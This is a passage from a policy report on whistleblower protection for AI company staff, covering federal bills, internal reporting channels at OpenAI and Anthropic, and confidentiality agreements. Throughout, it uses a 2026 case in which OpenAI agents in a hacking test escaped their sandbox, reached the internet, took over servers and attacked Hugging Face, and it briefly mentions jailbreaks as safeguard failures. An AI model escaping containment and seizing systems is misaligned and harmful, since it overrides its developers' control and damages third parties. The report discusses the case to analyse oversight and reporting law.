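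A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, the worker could take it to a jury in federal court. That option would have helped John Barnett, the Boeing whistleblower whose complaint was under federal investigation for nearly four years.

The bill refers to an aviation whistleblower law for its standard of proof. That law is one of a long series of sector-specific whistleblower laws described in Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The worker must show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment, as in California and under Sarbanes-Oxley. The employer then bears the heavier burden of proof.

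The deadlines are less clear. A worker would have six years from the retaliation to go to court, or three years from learning the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the worker must first complain to the Department of Labor under procedures the bill adopts from the aviation law, which allows only 90 days. Unless Congress sets a longer period, a worker who waited four months might lose the right to sue.

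A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an arbitration agreement could not keep the worker out of court. SB 53 has no such rule on arbitration.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The bill's most disputed phrase is "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to delete. In their view, it would require a worker to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The law for federal employees has no condition about the employer's response, and they say that no other federal whistleblower law has one either. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so the company could cite almost anything it had done, however superficial, as a defence.

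This slightly overstates the burden, because a worker would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond properly. But even a reasonable belief requires some knowledge of what the company has done. A tester who finds a dangerous ability may never hear that managers have delayed the launch or alerted a government agency. If the tester then goes to a regulator, the company can argue that a reasonable person would have asked first.

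The wording causes a worse problem when a danger is first reported. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model can plan a serious attack on a power grid, tells a manager that afternoon, and is fired on Tuesday. When the tester made the report, the company had not yet had time to respond, so it had not failed to respond. A court reading the bill literally could conclude that the tester had reported only a danger, not a failure to respond to one, and was therefore not protected. It is very unlikely that the bill's sponsors wanted this result.

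The condition has some merit. AI companies routinely look for dangerous abilities in their models, and a company that finds one, restricts access to the model and informs the government has behaved well. Without the condition, an employee could give any member of Congress confidential details of a danger that the company was handling properly, and claim protection. A company given the chance to act first may also fix the problem sooner than a regulator could, and officials may receive fewer reports about problems that staff have already solved.

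These aims are reasonable, but the condition is a poor way to achieve them. A danger that the company really has under control may no longer be substantial. New York deals with timing separately, by requiring most workers to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body. Congress could delete the disputed words and, if it wanted companies to have the first chance to act, add a rule like New York's. The law would then protect the tester's report on Monday, but the added rule would give a hostile company early warning of a complaint.

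The OpenAI case shows how much the condition could matter. The bill would cover both a contractor and the engineer outside the risk team, who had little protection in California for a letter about the events of May, and neither would have to predict 50 deaths. But OpenAI could reply that it was still looking into the agents' behaviour and had always patched such holes before. The engineer's case would be much stronger after 7 July, when OpenAI had let the tests resume after finding that agents had taken over a server. Without the disputed words, the engineer could have written in May with far more confidence of being protected.

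By 19 July, agents had administrator control of a research cluster, which could count as a security lapse that exposed OpenAI's models to theft. A worker might have been able to report that lapse without assessing the company's response.

### Changes the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants

In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies, and a research centre jointly published an analysis by Gitau and colleagues. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the disputed words and making several additions.

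The most important change would protect outside evaluators. An evaluator usually works for a testing organization, which holds the agreement with the developer, so the bill would not protect the evaluator if the developer retaliated. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also forbid retaliation by any company with contractual influence over that person's work, whether or not it pays them. Narrow definitions caused a similar problem under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

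But developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and some might admit fewer if ending the arrangement could lead to a lawsuit. A court might also hesitate to order a company to give a particular tester access to an unreleased model again. The proposal would work better alongside a legal duty to give evaluators access, which several of the bills below include.

Another change would cover violations of state AI laws. As drafted, the bill would not protect a worker who reported only that a company had broken SB 53. This gap mainly affects the company's employees in states with weaker laws, because section 1102.5 already protects such reports in California. Gitau and colleagues would also list state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. The bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying whether that includes state agencies.

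One paper recommends that double back pay expressly include equity, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. It estimates from self-reported data that median total pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year. If half of that is equity, a fired engineer who lost two years' pay would receive about $1.1 million in double back pay if the court counted only salary, or about $2.2 million if it also counted equity. An engineer deciding whether to report something would not know which figure to expect.

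Workers on visas who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country, but the bill does not mention immigration status. The proposal would count it as retaliation if an employer withdrew or failed to renew a visa petition because of a disclosure. The government would let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Protection would begin once there was a credible showing of retaliation, because winning several years later does little for someone who has already had to leave. Some workers who expected to be fired might file weak complaints to gain time, though they would still need supporting documents. A bigger obstacle may be that the bill would lose votes if it addressed immigration.

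Gitau and colleagues would also have courts presume retaliation if the employer acted within 90 days of a disclosure, copying a California rule. If a researcher wrote to a regulator on 1 March, a company that fired them on 20 May would have to rebut the presumption, but one that waited until 10 June would not. The presumption would help most when a company left no written evidence of its motives. However, an employer could avoid it by waiting, and an employee who expected to be fired could make a disclosure to gain its protection. It might add less than it seems to, because the contributing-factor standard already makes the worker's initial burden of proof fairly easy to meet.

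Other proposals would increase the penalties for retaliation. Fines could reach 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Managers who retaliated deliberately could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Courts could also intervene before a case was over, as they can under SB 53, and companies could not use contracts that discourage protected reports, a rule borrowed from securities regulation. Early intervention would probably help workers more than the prison terms, which even Gitau and colleagues expect prosecutors to use rarely.

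### What employers might object to

Organized opposition to the whistleblower bill has been slight. Bullock and Arnold noted in June 2025 that industry had not pushed back substantially, but warned that objections could still come. They added that the bill would not delay a product or prescribe any safety practice, and that investors and commentators who usually oppose AI regulation had reacted well to the whistleblower provisions in SB 53. The bill may still concern employers because it would ban discrimination over a broad range of reports, as Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains in its summary, *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*.

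The bill also covers far more than the frontier developers that prompted it. Its definition of AI excludes common products such as word processors but includes most other software that learns from data, and almost any business can count as an employer. A bank clerk who reported that a loan-scoring system broke federal law would be covered. Employers could reasonably ask why the clerk should get double back pay when a colleague who reported the same violation by a human loan officer might not. Congress could meet this objection by limiting the bill to frontier developers and their contractors, but this would exclude smaller companies whose models can also be dangerous.

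Trade secrets are the more serious concern. Bullock and Arnold think the bill keeps them safe because it protects only disclosures made to officials or within the company. That is mostly right, but those officials include "any Member of Congress", which means 535 people and their staff, few of whom have a secure system for receiving details of a dangerous model. A designated office would be safer, although some workers trust their own representative more than an agency.

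### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. The amendment becomes part of the final bill only if the Senate adopts it and it survives negotiations with the House.

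Also in June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combined incident reporting, whistleblower protection and an override of state law. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in yearly revenue would have 15 days to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, any loss of control of a model, or any failure of its "risk-mitigation measures", even if the incident hurt no one.

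The last category is too broad as written. A safeguard fails whenever a user talks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, so the category could produce thousands of reports a day for a popular model.

The draft's whistleblower section defines an AI violation more narrowly than Grassley's bill does. It counts only breaches of federal law, which leaves out mishandled dangers and security lapses. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. Those paragraphs cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, regardless of how the employer responded. They also protect people who refuse an illegal order or help a colleague with a complaint, two protections that Gitau and colleagues want to add to Grassley's bill.

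If courts applied the borrowed paragraphs to private employees, the draft would in some ways protect AI workers better than the bill written for them. But Congress wrote those paragraphs for government staff, and a company could argue that nothing a private employee reports counts as a disclosure under them. Workers would not know whether the paragraphs covered them until someone had lost a job and sued. Writing the danger test into the draft itself would be much safer.

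### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it in two House committees in September, with no action since the day it was introduced.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every company that has trained a frontier model to report four kinds of critical safety incident to a new official in the Department of Commerce: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The company would have to report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If death or serious injury is imminent, it would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

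The list resembles California's, except that theft of weights and loss of control would be reportable even if they hurt nobody. Only the deception category excludes evaluations, so a model that escaped during a test would count. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets "loss of control" as covering any escape from a sandbox. This is plausible, but the bill does not define the term, and a company could say that it kept control as long as it could switch the model off.

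On the broader reading, OpenAI would have had to report by about 29 May, three days after its staff saw agents on the internet and six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the June draft's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due around 10 June.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million. Unlike the three state laws, the bill would also apply these penalties to smaller frontier developers.

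However, the reports could contain little detail. The bill requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, although officials could require more by regulation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also criticizes the bill for giving the official who receives the reports no power to demand documents. Employees would be well placed to fill the gaps, and the bill would let them, like any member of the public, submit confidential reports. But the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower section. The commentary concludes that employees who used this channel "just can't keep their job afterward".

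That claim is too strong for California and New York. In California, section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told a federal agency that the company had broken the act. The claim could well be true in states with weaker laws.

| Proposal | Last recorded step | Incidents the company must report | Disclosures it would protect | Override of state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senate committee, May 2025 | None | Breaches of federal law, mishandled dangers, security lapses | None |
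| Defence bill amendment | Submitted June 2026 | None | Nearly the same | Presumably none |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Access to weights, failed safeguards, loss of control, within 15 days | Breaches of federal law; dangers, if courts accept the borrowed wording | Laws on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | House committees, July 2026 | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception, within 72 hours | None | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |

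Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* would also require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one by order. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so it is unclear which state protections would survive.

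### Federal override of state protections

The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill's text does not name them, and a state could argue that a law already in force is not "new".

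The sponsors want a single national standard instead of differing state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026). For incident reports alone, this would be an improvement, because the federal definition is broader than the states' and the federal penalties are higher. But states could no longer go further. California could not adopt the stronger reporting rules that OpenAI and others have requested, and New York's new office could not add its own.

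The override also has no starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. The Department of Commerce would then have 180 days to set up its reporting system, and companies would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. For several months, companies might not have to report a stolen model to anyone unless lives were in imminent danger. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that a court might strike down the federal transparency duties but leave the override in place. In the June draft, the override and the reporting duties would expire together after three years, but the FRONTIER Act has no such limit. Congress could fix both problems by suspending each state rule only while an equivalent federal duty is in force.

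Neither proposal expressly overrides state whistleblower laws. Both exempt generally applicable laws, which should preserve California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the general Illinois act. The whistleblower section of SB 53 is less secure because it applies only to AI developers. It would probably survive, since a ban on retaliation doesn't require a company to make disclosures or report incidents, but a developer could challenge it.

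Employees could still lose protection indirectly, because section 1102.5 covers reports of violations and the override would remove some of the rules a company can violate. SB 53 forbids materially false public statements about catastrophic risk, while the FRONTIER Act penalizes falsehoods only in particular documents: the report a company publishes when it deploys a model (if the company knows the statement is false), its registration statement and, for the largest developers, the reports they send the government after an outside assessment. The hypothetical executive, for example, told reporters that none of the company's models could help make a biological weapon. Today any California employee can report that denial as a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would break no federal AI rule and California might be unable to enforce its own, so the employee would have to rely on general laws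 against misleading the public.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* suggests restoring the June draft's whistleblower section to the FRONTIER Act. Grassley's text would be a better choice if Congress first deleted the four disputed words, because it states the danger test directly and covers security lapses. An employee could then report the false denial as evidence of a danger, even if no rule forbade the denial.

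## Internal reporting channels

Most employees who find a danger tell someone at work before they consider contacting a regulator or a member of Congress. An internal reporting channel is any route a company provides for this, from a talk with a manager to a website that accepts anonymous messages. California has required large frontier developers to offer an anonymous channel since January 2026. Outsiders know little about how well these channels work because most of the companies have not published their full rules or any figures.

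### Legal requirements

California's SB 53 lets covered employees use the company's anonymous channel to report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Each month, the company must tell the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. An anonymous employee can receive these updates only if the channel is two-way, which usually means it issues a random password for logging back in. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

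The rest is up to the company. It can choose who investigates and has no deadline for finishing, and the section does not expressly forbid managers from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report. SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to a missing or useless channel. A covered employee could ask a court to order the company to provide an anonymous channel, but suing would probably reveal who they are.

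Illinois will require an internal channel from 1 January 2027. The text from the Illinois General Assembly copies California's channel duties almost word for word, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the requirement as going beyond California's approach. Illinois's additions concern reporting outside the company. Covered employees may also report to the state's emergency management agency or use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, though California offers a similar hotline.

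The Illinois channel is weaker in other ways. Workers cannot sue under the act, and its penalties do not cover the channel. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts only in 2028, so for the first year, breaking a framework promise will not be a violation that staff can report under the act. The yearly audits cover the section on frameworks but not the one on whistleblowers, so an auditor may never test the channel.

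Companies that signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) have promised to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists seven signs of one, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that staff use, and a yearly notice to workers about the company's whistleblower policy. Kodama and Chen present the yearly notice as a commitment, but the Code gives it only as an example of an indicator. The promise not to retaliate is on the same list, so it is also less firm than it sounds.

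The EU's Whistleblower Directive is stricter about timing. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel. According to Ganz and Koch, companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal reporting policy, in October 2024, and has published the most since. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy, from "AI safety concerns", which can be any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers or society. Anyone covered can report either kind to the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous system that Compliance manages.

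Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a much narrower document, which covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on dangerous capabilities. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), other policies, still private, cover lawbreaking and other misconduct. AIWI adds that outside research partners and testing organizations also seem able to report under the December document, and that few laws protect them. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is useful because an employee who is unsure may be willing to ask a question but not to make an accusation.

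| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of the scaling policy; the rules for other concerns are private |
| Who receives it | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Route to the board | Safety and Security Committee or Audit Committee, if staff escalate it | Promised in 2024 for reports about the officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, for any concern | Yes, for breaches of the scaling policy |
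| Figures on use | None | None |

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. It mentions anonymity only for the channel on the scaling policy. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel for reporting any violation of the act, so either Anthropic's private policies provide one or Anthropic doesn't meet this requirement.

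The other large developers have published less. In a survey printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's general code of conduct, which AIWI does not count as a published whistleblowing policy. Meta had not published one by January 2026 either. AIWI's comparison leaves out Microsoft, whose public code of conduct covers all staff and allows anonymous reports. None of these four companies has made public how it would handle a report about a dangerous model.

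None of the six companies in AIWI's *AI Companies* publishes data on what happens to internal reports. Some may not welcome pressure to disclose more. The technology news site The Information reports that one of them, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for published policies.

A company has good reasons to hide the contents of a report, but little reason to hide who reads it and how soon, since this gives nothing away to competitors. Publishing a policy does expose a company to criticism that its rivals avoid. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also lists four duties under SB 53 that the policy does not mention: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, notice to staff of their rights, and a separate procedure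 when a report accuses senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot tell from the policy.

SB 53 and OpenAI differ on what "good faith" means. SB 53 opens the channel to anyone who honestly believes there is a danger or a violation. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief, and its promise not to retaliate depends on good faith. An employee who was sincere but badly mistaken could therefore use the channel and not be protected by the promise. However, the only example of bad faith that OpenAI gives is a report the person knows to be false or misleading.

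### One report, step by step

Around 26 May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw that agents in a hacking test had reached the internet without permission. If a team member had reported this anonymously on the Integrity Line the next day, OpenAI's January policy would have applied.

The reporting software would probably have protected the writer's identity at intake. OpenAI states that it has no access to the metadata that could identify an anonymous reporter. But if only six people had seen the agents' message board, the contents of the report would have narrowed the possible writers to those six. A report is safer for its author when it relies on a log that 200 people can open than when it quotes a meeting of four. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to try to identify someone who used the line anonymously, but the main text of the 2026 version has no such sentence. Intake has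 failed if a manager starts asking the team who has been talking to Compliance.

The Compliance team would then have triaged the report. An escaped agent sounds like an AI safety concern, and for those OpenAI asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If Compliance and the experts it consults think so, they can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and take it no further. This could easily have happened in May. A month later, on-call staff looked at related activity and advised that the test need not stop. The warning sign is a reply that describes who was involved in the decision but does not address the facts in the report.

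Whether a report is classed as a safety concern or as misconduct matters because only misconduct gets a formal investigation. OpenAI gives failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but classes any violation of law on the safe development of AI as misconduct. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework, the same failure could belong in either category. A company that wanted to avoid an investigation could class it as a safety concern.

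An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns the case. Conflicts will be hard to avoid at any AI company, because few people understand a given hacking test and many of them work for the manager who runs it. It is a serious problem if the investigator answers to the manager concerned or depends on that manager's staff to interpret the logs. It is also a bad sign if nobody has copied the logs within the first few days.

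AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not rule out the company claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions with its lawyers about a report. If OpenAI later fired the reporter and the reporter sued, the company might be able to keep its own findings out of the case.

For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. In this example, those deadlines would have been 29 May and 26 June, by which time agents were starting to take control of an internal server. For a safety concern, OpenAI sets no deadline and promises only that Compliance will say when its review has ended. SB 53 would still require a monthly update for a covered employee. Two updates in the same words suggest that nobody is working on the case. Ganz and Koch argue that the main deterrent to whistleblowers is the belief that nothing will happen, so silence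 probably discourages later reports as well.

OpenAI's responders now have 30 minutes to rule out a severe automated alert before they must pause the activity that triggered it. The published policy sets no such deadline when an employee reports the same event. OpenAI could fix this by sending any report of an ongoing escape directly to the on-call team.

Escalation is the last and slowest step. Compliance could have sent the report to senior leaders, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it did not have to, because SB 53 requires only quarterly sharing. If OpenAI had already briefed its directors for the second quarter when the report came in, they might not have seen it until 30 September, 81 days after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

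An executive can also fail to pass on a report that would delay their own launch. Signs of this are that Compliance cannot say when a director read the report, or that directors receive only a count of reports. The policy describes no appeal for an employee who suspects this has happened. Reports that accuse an officer are harder still to handle, because SB 53 requires the company to withhold the report from that officer but not from the people who work for them.

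OpenAI may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after some misconduct investigations close, to ask about retaliation. This is a good practice, but the policy does not clearly extend it to safety concerns. The check-in would also miss later retaliation, such as a poor annual review.

### Evidence from other industries

Most of the available numbers concern ordinary misconduct, not AI. The Ethics Resource Center, an American research group, surveyed 6,420 workers in 2013. It found that 41% had seen misconduct in the past year, and 63% of those witnesses reported it. Of those who reported, 21% said they suffered retaliation. In the group's 2011 survey, only 18% of people who reported misconduct had ever told anyone outside the company, and 2% had gone outside without trying an internal route.

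These figures rely on workers' own accounts. Some workers will have mistaken an unrelated setback for punishment, and others may not have noticed that they missed a promotion because they had reported a problem. Still, a risk of around one in five is high enough to deter people, especially at companies where equity can make up about half of an engineer's pay.

*Call on AI Companies*, an open appeal for published policies, cites data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for tips that lead to successful cases. Three-quarters of the recipients had first tried to raise the matter internally. This shows that people are willing to use internal channels, but it is weak evidence of how often the channels fail, because employees whose companies fixed the problem had no reason to go to the SEC and are missing from the data.

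Reporting internally may increase a person's risk of retaliation, as AIWI suggests, but the figure it cites is not enough to establish this. In research by Kohn and colleagues, internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law, but that share depends partly on how many people report internally. Suppose 950 employees report a problem internally, 50 go to a regulator, and 20% of each group suffer retaliation. Internal reporters would make up 190 of the 200 cases, or 95%, even though both groups faced the same risk.

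Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports at listed American companies and found that firms with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. The reports may not have caused this, since a well-run company might both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits. Still, a low number of reports is not reassuring. If an AI company with 5,000 staff announced that its channel had received two safety reports in a year, the most likely explanations would be that staff did not know about the channel, did not trust it, or raised their concerns in meetings instead.

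OpenAI encourages people to raise concerns in meetings because, it says, AI safety questions need a lot of context. Most of them probably do belong there. But this makes the reporting channel's figures harder to interpret, which is a reason to publish survey results with them. The EU Code already suggests the right questions: whether staff know about the channels and feel comfortable using them. A company could also publish how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them, how many reached the board, and how many led to a change. If it receives only a few reports a year, it might have to combine several years' figures to avoid identifying anyone.

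### Whether to report internally first

Companies want to hear about a problem before a regulator does. OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report internally first but does not require it, and promises not to retaliate against those who go to an outside authority without telling the company. California's statutes do not require employees to report internally first either. In New York, employees who go to a public body are usually protected only if they have made a good-faith attempt to tell a supervisor.

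For most concerns, the company's preference that employees report internally first is sensible. Colleagues can often explain within an hour how a bug caused an alarming test result. Regulators have few people who could do the same, and they will take a report more seriously if the company has already had a chance to answer it. An internal report also keeps details of a dangerous model within the company.

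The main argument against reporting internally is that it warns the company, which gives managers who act in bad faith time to delete records or build a file on the employee. AIWI quotes advice from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, particularly those run by the legal department. Company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass a complaint to the government. AIWI's own, more moderate advice is to talk to an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. Reporting internally can also leave employees with less legal protection, since the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

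An employee who sees a model escaping should tell whoever can switch it off, and the law should let them tell the authorities at the same time. Urgent dangers are usually treated as an exception to internal reporting, and New York lets workers skip that step when a danger is imminent and serious. In frontier AI, however, the company is often the only one that can stop the danger quickly. On 27 May, someone at OpenAI could have shut down the test in minutes, whereas a letter to the attorney general might have taken days to reach someone who understood it. If thieves have already copied the weights, the company can no longer fix the problem alone, and the police may be as useful as the security team.

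Requiring the employee to wait for the company's answer would work badly in either case, because the employee may not learn what the company has done and a manager can keep asking for more time. It would be better to protect both reports from the start. Companies may object, correctly, that officials would receive alarms about problems that staff had already solved, but an official can close such a case with a phone call.

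Internal reporting is much less useful when leadership is the problem. In the hypothetical case of the executive who falsely told reporters that none of the company's models could help make a biological weapon, a report to Compliance would reach people whose careers may depend on that executive. Nothing about the case requires a decision within minutes, so the employee loses little by reporting outside the company. The evidence is also safer if the executive does not know that anyone is collecting it.

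A direct route to the board would help if the directors are independent. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board, not executives or lawyers, govern the channel, and that staff ideally be able to write to it directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. This requirement has applied to Anthropic since it went public in November 2026. Extending this duty to safety would be a small change for companies that already run such a system. A route to the board would not help an employee who objects to a decision the board itself approved, such as a release that went ahead despite a failed test. That employee needs an outside authority, and a law requiring them to tell the board first would only delay the report.

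## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and going public

An employee who takes a concern outside the company usually has to reveal something they have promised in writing to keep secret. Frontier developers have staff sign confidentiality agreements when they join, and sometimes again when they leave. Trade secret law also applies. The Institute for Law & AI defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to protect. Anyone who wrongly discloses one can be sued or even prosecuted.

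### What secrecy protects

Keeping some of these secrets, especially model weights, protects the public as well as the company. Details of a security flaw help attackers until someone fixes the software. Publishing a prompt that gets a model to give instructions for making a pathogen would prove that the model is unsafe, but it could also help someone make the pathogen. Internal records may also contain private conversations or source code from customers who have no part in the dispute.

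An employee who wrongly publishes an attack method cannot withdraw it, whereas a company that wrongly withholds a test result can release it later. The employee may also have seen only part of the evidence.

Secrecy can help safety work inside the company too. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in June 2024 that AI companies had long let staff voice worries about the technology in public as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if those staff claimed a right to break that rule. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues had sought out her ethical concerns about launches even though this could delay them. Both could be right, because Askell was describing objections made inside the company and Achiam was mainly worried about disclosures outside it.

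### What secrecy hides

The company decides what is confidential, and its contracts may define the term to include everything that is not public. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, gives the example of a company whose staff openly say in internal discussions that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could not repeat this outside the company, although doing so would mostly embarrass the company and would not help anyone copy its technology.

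A contract can silence people even if no court would enforce it. The institute notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against legitimate whistleblowers, but an employee cannot know in advance what a court will do. Some companies may write broad agreements as a precaution, without intending to silence anyone.

Much of this conflict depends on what the employee discloses and to whom. Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, proposes letting anyone voice opinions based on public information. Under this proposal, confidential details about a risk, including trade secrets, could go to the board, a regulator or an independent expert body that must keep them secret. The public could be told about the risk, but not the trade secrets. An employee could publish more only if all this failed. The expert body might also announce that it had received several worrying reports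 about a company, without giving the details.

Under this scheme, many employees could report dangers without exposing the secrets that most need protection. An employee doesn't need to hand over model weights to show that a company skipped a safety test. Cases are harder when the danger can't be understood without the technical details, or when no competent authority is willing to listen.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

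Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that had little to do with technical secrets. According to a Vox report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. A non-disparagement clause like this one covers true statements and opinions about public facts, so it does nothing to protect model weights or customers' data.

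Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have restricted his right to criticize the company. He understood from the paperwork that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. Sayidali and colleagues valued the equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing to sign did not free him to describe everything he had seen, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

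Vox published the terms in mid-May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", Business Insider reports, and said he had not known about the threat to take it back. A few days later, Vox published leaked documents, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. Gizmodo reports that he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk.

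Altman could have signed without noticing the clause, but Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration to support a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. On 23 May 2024, it told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company released them from the ban on criticizing it, unless it had also promised not to criticize them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

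Some former employees still had reasons to be careful. In certain emails, OpenAI said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left years earlier, kept quiet at first because the agreement still seemed to forbid any mention of its existence. A private company that controls sales of its equity could also punish critics by limiting how much they could sell, without cancelling their shares. CNBC reported that in at least two of the sales OpenAI organized, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current ones up to $10 million.

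In June 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the agreements were illegal. In a follow-up letter on 1 July, their lawyers wrote that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also had to give up the awards that the SEC pays for successful tips.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared the whistleblowers' letter with reporters, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had granted it. This was a good question because employees who have to ask for permission reveal to the company that they want to talk.

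The SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No public penalty appears to have followed.

### The Right to Warn letter

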